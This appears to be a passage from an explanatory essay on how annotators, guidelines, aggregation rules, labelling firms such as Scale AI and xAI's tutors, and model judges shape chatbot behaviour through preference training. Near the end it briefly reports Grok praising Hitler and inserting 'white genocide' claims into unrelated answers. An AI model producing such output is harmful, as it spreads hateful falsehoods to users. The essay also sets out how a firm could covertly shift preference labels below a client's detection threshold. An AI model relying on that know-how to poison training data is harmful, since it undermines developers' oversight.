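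Yet training changed the length of answers much more than their formatting. The small model's average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The share of formatted answers, adjusted for length, rose only from 58 to 62 per cent in the small model, which is within the variation between training runs, and hardly at all in the larger one. The models had still learned something about formatting. The scores implied by their probabilities predicted annotators' choices nearly seven percentage points better when the two answers differed in formatting than when they didn't. Labels that favour two features equally can therefore change one much more than the other in what users read, and a developer can't calculate the effect from the labels alone.

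The researchers also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from such votes. Suppose every annotator gives a bonus to answers with a certain feature. The votes would be identical if the annotators had no bias and the feature really made answers better by that amount. Comparing annotators shows who favours the feature more than others do, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. In the Beijing case, no one could tell from the votes alone whether praise makes an answer better or the annotators are biased towards it.

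A developer who decides that a feature is irrelevant can correct for it. *BA-DPO* adds a number to the training formula to represent how much annotators favour the feature, so that this number, rather than the model, can account for the preference. This removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift towards the planted names and about half of the added length, but the developer has to name the feature in advance. An existing method that gives more weight to the groups of annotators a model serves worst removed only 4 to 18 per cent of the shift towards the names, because reweighting groups does little about a bias that most of them share.

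Some shared preferences are harder to name than length. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after training on human feedback to find words that had become more common. They then imitated the feedback stage by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words, and people tended to choose the versions with them. The experiment shows that ordinary comparisons can reward certain words without anyone asking for them, although it can't show that Meta's annotators had the same taste. The taste need not be strong to affect the model, since in the table above a 53 per cent preference becomes 77 per cent at a β of 0.1.

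### What the guideline and the annotator add

The 60/40 example assumes that a guideline can influence how annotators label. In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a detailed guideline removed most of the disagreement, which is good evidence that a guideline can do this when it states a rule. Guidelines can also influence annotators through the examples they contain. Parmar and colleagues (2023) call this instruction bias. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, they examined 14 collections of test questions for language models. Annotators had written the questions after reading instructions with a few samples. The samples often followed a pattern, such as a recurring phrasing, and the annotators copied it so often that it was over-represented in the data. Models then did well on questions that fitted the pattern but poorly on the rest.

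Those collections are old and tested reading comprehension and similar skills, not chatbot answers, but annotators who write example answers for a chatbot do much the same job. If a guideline's sample answer about Beijing ends with a warm recommendation, annotators may well end their answers about Lagos and Lima with one too. The requester would never have stated a rule about tone, so an outsider reading the rules would not find one.

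Older research examines how annotators' backgrounds and beliefs relate to their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked people of differing backgrounds and politics to rate how toxic social media posts were, and also measured their beliefs. Conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. Because they were more lenient towards one kind of post and stricter towards the other, a requester couldn't correct their labels by raising or lowering all of them.

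Annotators' beliefs affect their labels, but the resulting differences could still disappear in training. To find out whether they do, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different people's labels.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did this with 1,095 participants, nearly all from the United States or Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety training. To give participants a range of views, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy.

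People who rated the same answer gave it different ratings about 85 per cent of the time. Part of the disagreement was between demographic and political groups. According to the paper's summary, men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These figures are odds ratios, so the differences in probability are smaller than they sound. If a woman had an even chance of rating an answer above a given point on the toxicity scale, a comparable man's chance would be about 45 per cent. On emotional awareness, if a White participant had an even chance, a comparable Black participant's would be about 59 per cent. If a liberal had an even chance, a comparable conservative's would be about 56 per cent. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five ratings.

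The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the results.

| Training ratings compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
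| White rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

The differences, as given in the paper's introduction, are 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points. They are small, but they show that differences between groups of annotators can persist after training. They appeared only in the quality the participants had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

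In the last two rows, the models trained on ratings from Black and conservative participants scored lower, even though these participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware. A plausible explanation is that training on more lenient ratings changes a model less. The choice of judge may also have affected the scores. If GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness is closer to White participants' views, a model trained on those views will score higher. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 answers, which suggests that it made few gross errors but can't rule out a bias that the experts shared.

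### The aggregation rule and the rating scale

Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they kept the same participants and changed how they processed the ratings. They compared five aggregation rules by how much each lowered the models' toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Aggregation rule | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
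| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. In this experiment, a routine data-processing decision mattered more than whether men or women did the rating.

The majority vote's weak result probably doesn't mean that majorities are wrong. Each answer had only 3.1 raters on average, on a five-point scale, so three people could easily give three different ratings. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which may explain why the majority vote did hardly better than picking a single rater. Keeping only unanimous items meant discarding about 85 per cent of the material, so the weak result there could come simply from having less data. Averaging also leaves just one label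 per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that the intensity of people's judgments carries useful information that a vote discards. With twenty raters per answer, the majority vote would presumably be more stable and might lose less.

The rating scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes/no ratings. The 0.044 difference between the five-point and yes/no scales is only slightly larger than the gender difference. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the five-point ratings they had already collected, and dropped neutral ratings from the yes/no version, so we don't know how participants would have answered a yes/no question. The training method also mattered. When models were trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness,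 DPO lowered toxicity about eight times as much as a reinforcement learning method using the same ratings.

Several features of the experiment limit how far these results generalize. The researchers limited the prompts to gender so that everyone would judge the same subject. Men and women might be expected to disagree about gender, and the gap between them could be smaller on questions about tax or travel. Each answer had few raters, so most answers had only one or two ratings from any particular group, and the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings for each quality. Agreement within each group was also low. The seven models were small versions from which their makers had removed the usual safeguards. They started with a great deal of toxicity that fine-tuning could remove, and two of them scored no better than chance on a test of general knowledge. A developer fine-tuning a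 large commercial model might see smaller or different effects.

### Evidence that annotators often agree

Which group does the labelling matters little if groups rarely disagree. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 people on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to an anxious team. Ten people judged each dilemma. The researchers then calculated how often people in each demographic group chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled course of action.

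The averages were similar across groups. Men and women both chose the assertive option 49 per cent of the time, and American and English participants both chose the empathetic option 42 per cent of the time. The largest difference between age groups was about six percentage points, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic option more often than people aged 45 to 54.

This is evidence against the idea that every label reflects the annotator's demographic group, but it is limited. Each figure is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, so the totals could match even if men favoured the assertive option more often at work and women more often within the family. The participants were mostly American and British, and the comparison didn't include politics or ethnicity, for which Ali and colleagues found their largest differences in emotional awareness. The two results are compatible, since people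 may broadly agree on how assertive to be with a colleague while disagreeing about which remarks are offensive. A person's own values or earlier judgments also predict their labels better than their demographic group does.

Even annotators who agree can share a bias that comes from their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their invented example, a fifth of all annotations come from people in this state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. By the arithmetic above, a model initially equally likely to give either answer would then give the validating one about 77 per cent of the time at a β of 0.1.

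Adding more annotators who worked under the same conditions wouldn't remove that shift, and it might not make the average much more precise. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the judgments of people in the same group have a modest correlation of 0.1, the average is only about as precise as one from 48 independent annotators.

Nobody has measured such an effect in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a method for auditing it, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct test would check whether annotators' choices change as they see more distressing prompts, but only developers and labelling firms have the records needed to run it. Outsiders could test whether a model is warm mainly when it answers distressed users, but a company might also have trained it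 to do that on purpose.

### Models that agree more than people do

Taubenfeld and colleagues also put their dilemmas to 25 language models, asking each model 20 times and telling it to choose one course of action. Where the human participants split evenly, a model gave the same recommendation more than 91 per cent of the time on average. In theory, preference training with a β of 0.1 could produce this uniformity from a split as narrow as 56/44 among a developer's annotators.

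But this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people, because ten different people naturally vary more than one model asked repeatedly, and a single person asked 20 times would probably be consistent too. A better comparison uses different models. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, at least 83 per cent agreed on average, even on the dilemmas that divided people most.

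That second result is harder to explain by labels alone, because the companies use different annotators and guidelines. Labelling could still have given their models the same leans, since labelling firms serve several developers and developers copy one another's methods. But the models also learned from much of the same text, which suggests a different cause.

### What labels inherit from pretraining

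In the formula, the model's output also depends on pretraining. If the starting model favours B over A by nine to one, the same 60/40 vote for A produces 87 per cent A at a β of 0.1, instead of 98. At a β of 0.5 it produces only 20 per cent, so most users still receive the answer that most annotators rejected. A developer can overcome this lean by lowering β or by collecting labels with a stronger preference, but how large either change must be depends on the starting model.

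The starting model can also affect what a reward model learns from labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) compared ten reward models with public weights. Those built from Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as words for achievement and control, while those built from Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about connection with others. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data with the same procedure, so it must have come from the starting models. This makes sense for a word list, because few comparisons bear on any one word and the reward model must rely on what it learned in pretraining. Labels would presumably matter more on a question whose answers annotators had compared thousands of times.

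Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ghost Annotator* that pretraining may also explain whose judgments models share. They had four Llama and Qwen models rate posts from four collections for hate speech, violence and similar qualities, then examined cases where a model chose a rating no human annotator had given. They used each model's uncertainty in those cases to build a profile, the "ghost annotator", and compared it with profiles of real annotators from around the world. On three of the four collections, all four models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The young African men were the largest group of annotators in the comparison, so a shortage of their labels there can't explain the distance.

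Two companies had trained these models separately, so Lai and colleagues suspect a common cause in the pretraining text or the design of the rating tasks. They didn't test either explanation. All four models had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers built the models' profiles from the same collection that the annotators had rated. In that test, different models were closest to different groups. Each profile consists of only three numbers, which may be too few to tell one model from another, so the method may partly explain the near-identical results.

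The missing comparison, between models before and after fine-tuning, appears in Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They used 23 models, including 11 for which both versions exist, to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. For each text they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings of different groups of annotators. Their score depends on how much probability one would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the group's:

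s = 1 − (probability moved × steps) / 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

Models that had only been pretrained matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.089 on average. That is equivalent to moving about 36 per cent of the probability one step further from Black annotators' ratings. Labels used in fine-tuning can't have caused this gap, because these models hadn't been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned versions had a smaller gap, 0.047, and matched annotators in general better. Part of the pretrained models' gap may come from having fewer Black annotators per text. It shrank when the researchers compared equal numbers of Black and White annotators, but most of those models still showed it.

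Fine-tuning also changed which annotators the models most resembled. Pretrained models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, whereas most fine-tuned ones were closest to the youngest. The change was larger when Occhipinti and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. Pretrained models then moved closer to that group's real ratings, whichever group it was. Fine-tuned models moved closer to White annotators when told to answer as one, but further from Black annotators when told to answer as one, especially when rating offensiveness. Black annotators had rated texts as slightly more offensive than average, and the fine-tuned models exaggerated this difference by about half. Fine-tuning combines written answers, preference comparisons and often text produced by other models, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the exaggeration.

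## Who controls the labels

In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the rule for combining ratings changed the models more than the choice between women's and men's ratings did. The researchers chose that rule, and the 1,095 people who supplied the ratings had no say in it. Labelling power, the ability to decide which labels count as correct, is therefore easier to trace if we split it into five:

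1. setting the categories
2. writing the guideline
3. choosing and dismissing annotators
4. settling disagreements
5. deciding which labels the model learns from

Whoever sets the categories decides whether annotators can mark the paracetamol question as an emergency, and the guideline's author decides whether a question about the maximum dose counts as one. If two annotators disagree, a reviewer may break the tie, and the developer may still drop the message from the training data as too ambiguous. A developer can also get more emergency labels without changing the guideline, by hiring annotators who already tend to see emergencies.

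The fifth power can cancel the other four. For example, Ali and colleagues kept only unanimous items, which discarded every item on which a minority had disagreed.

### Two labelling firms in 2019

Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks in June and July 2019 watching people use these powers at two labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews with annotators and managers at the two companies, managers at three larger labelling firms, and staff at a Berlin computer vision company that commissions labelled images. Both labelling companies practise impact sourcing, which means hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups for outsourced work at competitive prices. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company had three salaried staff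 and about 60 freelancers, who were all refugees or migrants from the Middle East and were paid by the picture.

In one Sofia project, a Spanish client wanted labels for photographs of damaged cars. The client sent a PDF of instructions and its own labelling software, which listed the permitted car parts in a sidebar. Annotators picked a part, outlined the damage, and graded its type and severity. An annotator the researchers call Ali selected the team, answered questions and reviewed the pictures every day, but he didn't know what the labels were for. When annotators' work diverged, the company called them into the office for "alignment meetings" to make their interpretations uniform.

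Another client, a Bulgarian company, emailed instructions for labelling faces by sex, age band and ethnicity. The instructions allowed seven ethnicities, none of them Arab or Middle Eastern, although nearly all the labelling firm's annotators came from the Middle East. Ali said the task was easy and nobody had asked him any questions about it. The firm's founder told the researchers that when in doubt, they would ask the client and usually obey.

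In the Buenos Aires project, by contrast, a large local corporation let the labelling firms choose the categories. It gave several firms the same trial task of counting and classifying the vehicles entering a petrol station. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as annotators suggested them. They debated whether an SUV is a car and whether an ambulance needs its own category. A reviewer said they weren't used to such ambiguity, and the quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most.

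| Power | Car damage | Faces | Petrol station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Client | Client | Annotators, with their superiors' approval |
| Guideline | Client | Client | None supplied |
| Choice of annotators | Labelling firm | Labelling firm | Labelling firm |
| Disagreements | Firm's coordinator and founder | Client | Team leader, then quality analyst, then client |
| Labels used | Client | Client | Client |

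When Miceli and colleagues asked staff at the labelling firms what quality meant, the staff essentially said it meant doing what the client expects. One reviewer had been sure she understood an earlier client's instructions until the client rejected the work. She concluded that she had misread the instructions rather than that they were unclear.

### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues explain this deference using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that then seem legitimate and natural. It works only if people accept someone's right to classify and fail to notice that the classification could have been different. Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary, meaning that they follow the interests of powerful people rather than any natural principle.

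The face-labelling project fits the concept closely. Ali accepted that the client was entitled to choose the categories and also treated them as plain facts about the faces. When a researcher said she would have trouble telling whether someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and told her everything was clear.

But an annotator who raises no objection may agree with the client, and interviewers can't always tell agreement from the effect of symbolic power. Hardly anyone would dispute what a car door is, for example. The petrol station case is better evidence of symbolic power, because the client had imposed no categories and the team still asked what the client would want.

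The choice of companies also limits the finding. Miceli and colleagues picked firms with traditional management because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there, and they expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. Their fieldwork can show how a hierarchy controls labels, but not how common such hierarchies are on platforms where annotators work alone. The fieldwork also concerned images, for which a client can often list every permitted answer in advance, which isn't possible when the client wants the better of two chatbot answers.

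### When annotators' own judgment matters more

Much of the earlier research that Miceli and colleagues cite treats annotators' own views as a major source of biased labels. There is good evidence for this. Sap and colleagues, for instance, found that people with different politics gave the same posts different toxicity ratings.

Such studies usually give all the annotators the same instructions, however, so they can find differences between annotators but not a bias in the instructions, which would affect everyone. Fieldwork at a firm that follows one client's categories has the opposite problem. The researchers see the client's influence everywhere but can't tell how other annotators would have handled cases the categories don't settle.

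Röttger and colleagues varied the instructions given to annotators in a hate-speech experiment. A detailed guideline removed most of the disagreement, whereas a short definition removed none. A client's view therefore dominates when the guideline covers most cases and reviewers enforce it. Annotators' own judgment matters more when the guideline is vague and few people label each item. OpenAI's InstructGPT project was closer to the second situation. Its contractors had broad instructions to prefer helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and most comparisons were judged by only one of them.

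Even then, the contractors had influence but little control. OpenAI had selected them with a screening test, and it could have rewritten the instructions, asked for more votes or replaced people whose choices it disliked. A contractor who liked cheerful prose could affect only the comparisons on their own screen, without knowing how OpenAI would use them. Habits that annotators share are harder for a requester to control, because a preference everyone has may go unnoticed.

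### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has its own large team of annotators, whom it calls AI tutors. Business Insider reported on their instructions in February 2025. According to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, xAI told the tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In the same onboarding documents, the company wrote that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". It also wanted Grok to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

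Rumage, in *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, adds that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. In one example, Grok had written that a diversity quota at Disney could help support "meaningful representation", and employees flagged the answer as a violation of its principles. Neither Snoswell nor Rumage includes a response from xAI to the Business Insider report.

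The rule against imposing opinions could justify flagging the Disney answer, since diversity quotas are contested. Judging whether tutors applied the rule evenly would require knowing how they treated an answer that rejected quotas just as firmly. The rule about false balance also gives power to whoever decides which debates have only one reasonable side.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to counter what he saw as a liberal bias in other chatbots, and he attributes Grok's alleged liberal lean to "woke content" on the internet. If he is right that Grok leans left, there is a case for telling tutors to look harder for left-slanted answers. Suppose tutors given that instruction catch 80 per cent of left-slanted answers and 40 per cent of right-slanted ones. If the model starts with 100 of each, 20 left-slanted and 60 right-slanted answers remain, so the instruction has created a slant to the right.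 If it starts with 300 left-slanted and 100 right-slanted answers, 60 of each remain, so the instruction has removed the slant to the left.

Part of the disagreement over xAI's guideline is therefore about the empirical question of how Grok would answer without it. The rest is about what should count as slanted, which tallying answers can't settle. The tutors couldn't settle it by evaluating the answers either, because they would be applying the disputed definition.

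xAI itself held all five powers over the work of these in-house tutors, and it used the third on a large scale in September 2025. According to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025), the company emailed its staff on a Friday night that it was cutting its team of generalist tutors. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that at least 500 people lost their jobs, a third of the 1,500-person annotation team. xAI was still hiring specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, which suggests that it wanted different skills, not different opinions. But a company that can replace a third of its annotators at once can also change who decides the cases its guideline doesn't cover.

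Control over the labels still didn't give xAI control over Grok's answers. In mid-2025, months after the Business Insider report, Musk was accusing the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Right-wing users complained of a liberal bent, and Grok described Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. The formula for preference training would predict this if the pretrained model leaned strongly in the opposite direction from the labels.

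Grok's best-known failures don't show what effect the tutors' guideline had, either. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, days after xAI changed its system prompt to tell it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Two months earlier it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and taxes, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought both Grok's instructions and its training material had probably contributed to the July posts. Isolating the effect of the labels would require comparing Grok before and after training on them.

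### Scale AI, its clients and Meta

Scale AI's position is more complicated because it labels data for other companies. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016. A year later it set up Remotasks, a platform where people, many of them in Southeast Asia and Africa, do small labelling jobs such as marking objects for self-driving cars. Its other platform, Outlier, recruits people with degrees, professional experience or fluency in particular languages to write and judge chatbot answers.

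Scale has also worked for the US Department of Defense since 2020. In 2022 it won a $250 million contract to give federal agencies access to its tools, and in 2023 the army's XVIII Airborne Corps put Donovan, Scale's system built on language models, on a classified network. Scale now builds applications for governments and companies and produces training data for AI developers, so in some projects it makes the system that uses the labels.

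In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's website, Fenkell (2026) argues that training data carries the expertise of the people who made it and "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". This agrees with what Miceli and colleagues found in firms much lower in the same industry. Fenkell adds that Scale has turned down revenue by refusing to train models for Chinese labs or sell them data. A labelling firm can therefore choose whose priorities it serves, a power not on the list of five. The post is also a sales argument, since Fenkell wrote it during a weekend of meetings with US defence leaders.

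In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. The shares carry no votes, but a Meta executive chairs Scale's board. Wang left Scale to run Meta's new "superintelligence" unit and kept a seat on Scale's board, Nguyen (2025) reported in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*. By December 2026 he was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

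Some of Scale's clients compete with Meta, and Fortune (2025) described concerns that Meta might see its rivals' work. Google, the largest client, bought $150 million of services in 2024, about 17 per cent of Scale's $870 million revenue. Google had set aside $200 million for 2025, according to Verdict, before Reuters reported that it planned to leave. OpenAI was leaving too, but told CNBC (2025) that it had begun winding down its work with Scale six to twelve months earlier and that the Meta deal hadn't influenced the decision.

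In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Jason Droege, then Scale's interim chief executive, said that Meta had no preferential access to anything. Scale's finance chief said in November that the company was "not captive to Meta". By then Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers, as CNBC (2025) noted, but it did list Meta.

Scale survived the departures. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reports that the company had its highest revenue yet in 2025 and that sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion. Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, became chief executive in August 2026. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December 2026, Sina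 Finance listed the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Department of Defense as clients.

That month Scale also cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers and writes that several clients had "paused" their business. This description is hard to reconcile with the 2025 reports, so some clients may have returned, or it may be out of date. Faisal also reports that the biggest labs are moving more of their data work in-house. This lets them choose the annotators themselves, which is the power that labelling firms hold most securely.

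### What a labelling firm could change unnoticed

A labelling firm recruits the annotators, explains the requester's guideline to them, answers most of their questions and decides which labels are good enough to deliver. It could alter the labels at any of these points, but its chance of going unnoticed depends on the kind of label.

If a firm mislabelled one photograph in a hundred and the client checked 200 at random, there would be about a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) that the sample contained no mislabelled photographs. A client who found one would probably recognise the error, since a cyclist marked as a pedestrian is plainly wrong.

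Preference comparisons give a firm more cover. InstructGPT's annotators agreed only about 73 per cent of the time, so a client who dislikes a particular choice has little reason to suspect interference. Imagine that annotators would normally split evenly between an admiring answer about Beijing and a balanced one, and that the firm raises the admiring share to 53 per cent with a few remarks in a training session. If the client checks n comparisons of this kind, the standard error of the share is about

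√(0.25 / n)

With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The three-point shift is less than two standard errors, so the client would have only about an even chance of detecting it with a conventional 5 per cent significance test. The client would need about 2,200 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance, and would also have to suspect this feature and know how the annotators would have split without the remarks. Preference training could then turn those three points into a much larger shift in the model's answers.

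Clients can protect themselves by comparing firms. Miceli and colleagues heard that large corporations sometimes send the same data to several labelling firms, and that important clients hire outside consultants to evaluate the results. If one firm's labelling shifted, its labels would differ from the others'. But using several firms multiplies the cost, and in the petrol station project the quality analyst said the client wouldn't pay even for cross-checking within one firm.

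The fieldwork in Sofia shows how a firm can change labels by accident. Ali translated the car-damage briefing into Arabic for annotators with little English. An intern at the company thought some staff lacked the vocabulary to explain the nuances of race and gender to the refugees who labelled the faces. A client who received a face marked "Caucasian" could not tell whether the annotator understood the word the same way.

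Deliberate alteration is harder to document. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that some of Scale's files were editable and calls this an alarming lapse in data protection. Editable files make tampering possible, but they aren't evidence that it happened. The concern in Fortune's report was that Meta might learn about its rivals' models, not that Scale might tamper with their data. Proving tampering would require the client's guideline, the annotators' original choices and the labels the firm delivered, and outsiders rarely have all three.

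A labelling firm also has a strong commercial reason to deliver what the client ordered. Google was ready to move $200 million of work over a possible conflict of interest, and a client who caught a firm altering labels would presumably leave faster. But the risk of losing a client deters a firm only if the client can detect the change, which is easier for labels on photographs of cyclists than for labels on opinions about Beijing.

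### Why annotators seldom object

Annotators are well placed to notice a bad category, because they see the items that don't fit it. But raising the problem takes time, and freelancers on piece rates aren't paid for that time. Several annotators, especially in Sofia, told Miceli and colleagues that deadlines were often hard to meet. They preferred clear instructions and few categories, but these are also the conditions under which annotators are least likely to challenge a client's view.

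Conditions on Remotasks have been worse. Pay for some tasks in the Philippines fell below one cent after the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. Payments often came late, and some workers reportedly received only a few per cent of what they had been promised. In 2022 the Oxford Internet Institute found that Remotasks met minimum standards of fair work on one of ten criteria. In early 2024 the platform closed in several countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Annotators in those countries who had spent months learning a client's guideline could not use their labelling work to contest the decision.

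The risk of rejection affects which labels annotators choose. Suppose an annotator earns 50 cents for each accepted label and nothing for a rejected one. She thinks the paracetamol message is a request for health information, but expects the reviewer to accept that label 30 per cent of the time and "self-harm" 90 per cent of the time. She would earn an average of 15 cents for the label she believes is right and 45 cents for the other. If her colleagues reason the same way, the firm will deliver labels with high agreement, and the developer won't learn that anyone saw the message differently.

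The fieldwork supports this explanation only in part. Most of the Sofia informants were satisfied with their pay. The annotators in Buenos Aires had a salary and benefits, so they lost no pay directly by asking a supervisor a question, yet they deferred to clients too. Pay by the item can't be the only cause. Some annotators seem to have agreed with the categories, and others were relieved that someone else would decide.

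Better-qualified annotators don't necessarily have more freedom at work. Scale AI closely monitors its highly educated data workers, according to a report described in *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026). Monitoring can catch people who cheat or paste in a chatbot's answers, but it also lets the firm see when a worker pauses for a long time over a doubtful instruction.

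Staff with more bargaining power do protest. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Meta drafted its own engineers to label data in 2026, the 6,500-person unit revolted openly, and even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". The engineers were protesting about their own jobs, not about what a label should be. Still, their complaints reached the company's leadership, while Ali didn't know what his client was building.

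### When a model applies the guideline

Developers can avoid these conflicts by using a model judge. Snoswell describes developers writing detailed manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems then use to score a chatbot's answers. When a model does the scoring, the third power becomes the choice of model. A model may still score the same answer differently on two attempts, but the developer can settle these disagreements by averaging the scores or rewriting the instructions, without annotators asking questions such as whether an SUV is a car.

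The rubric formula from Gunjal and colleagues shows how much control this gives whoever writes the principles. Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question has two criteria. Stating the maximum daily dose is "essential", with a weight of 1.0, and asking whether anyone has exceeded it is "important", with a weight of 0.7. An answer that only states the dose scores 1.0 / 1.7, or 0.59, and one that only asks about an overdose scores 0.41. If the writer swaps "essential" and "important", the scores swap too, and training favours the other answer. A developer who wanted the same reversal from human annotators would have to write a new guideline, brief people again and pay for new comparisons, and some of those people might object.

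The author has less control when the principles are vague. A judge needs little interpretation to check whether an answer states a maximum dose. If a model judge applied xAI's rule against imposing an opinion, the result would depend on what that model had learned to classify as an opinion. Reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma kept different leanings even after training on identical preference data. A judge may well have similar leanings when it applies a vague principle, which gives some of the control to whoever trained it. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so OpenAI's earlier decisions about labels may have affected their scores.

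Written principles can also give some annotators more power. A doctor who writes the rubric for a question about paracetamol decides what every answer to it must contain, rather than casting one vote between two answers. The developer still chooses the doctor and can edit the rubric's weights. Developers may not need doctors to write criteria for long, since model-written rubrics based on a reference answer did at least as well as human-written ones in tests by Gunjal and colleagues.

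Fewer people need to see the rules when a model applies them. xAI had about 1,500 annotators before the cuts of 2025, and instructions that so many people use are hard to keep from journalists. Only a few engineers may see a model judge's instructions, unless the developer publishes them. But developers can test the effect of a rule more easily with a model judge. They can delete one sentence from the principles, run the judge again on the same answers and count how many scores change. With human annotators, the same test would need a second group of people who had never read the deleted sentence.

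## Secrecy about labelling: what is hidden, and from whom

Outsiders know what xAI told its tutors only because journalists obtained the instructions. Companies also keep other facts about labelling secret, and each secret prevents outsiders from checking something different.

| What a company hides | From whom | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the labels | Annotators | Whether they want to work for that company, and who is responsible for their pay and instructions |
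| What the labels are for | Annotators | Whether the labels suit their use |
| The guideline | The public | Whether a slant in a system's answers came from its labelling instructions |
| That people labelled the data | Users | Whose judgment an answer reflects, and who may read what they type |

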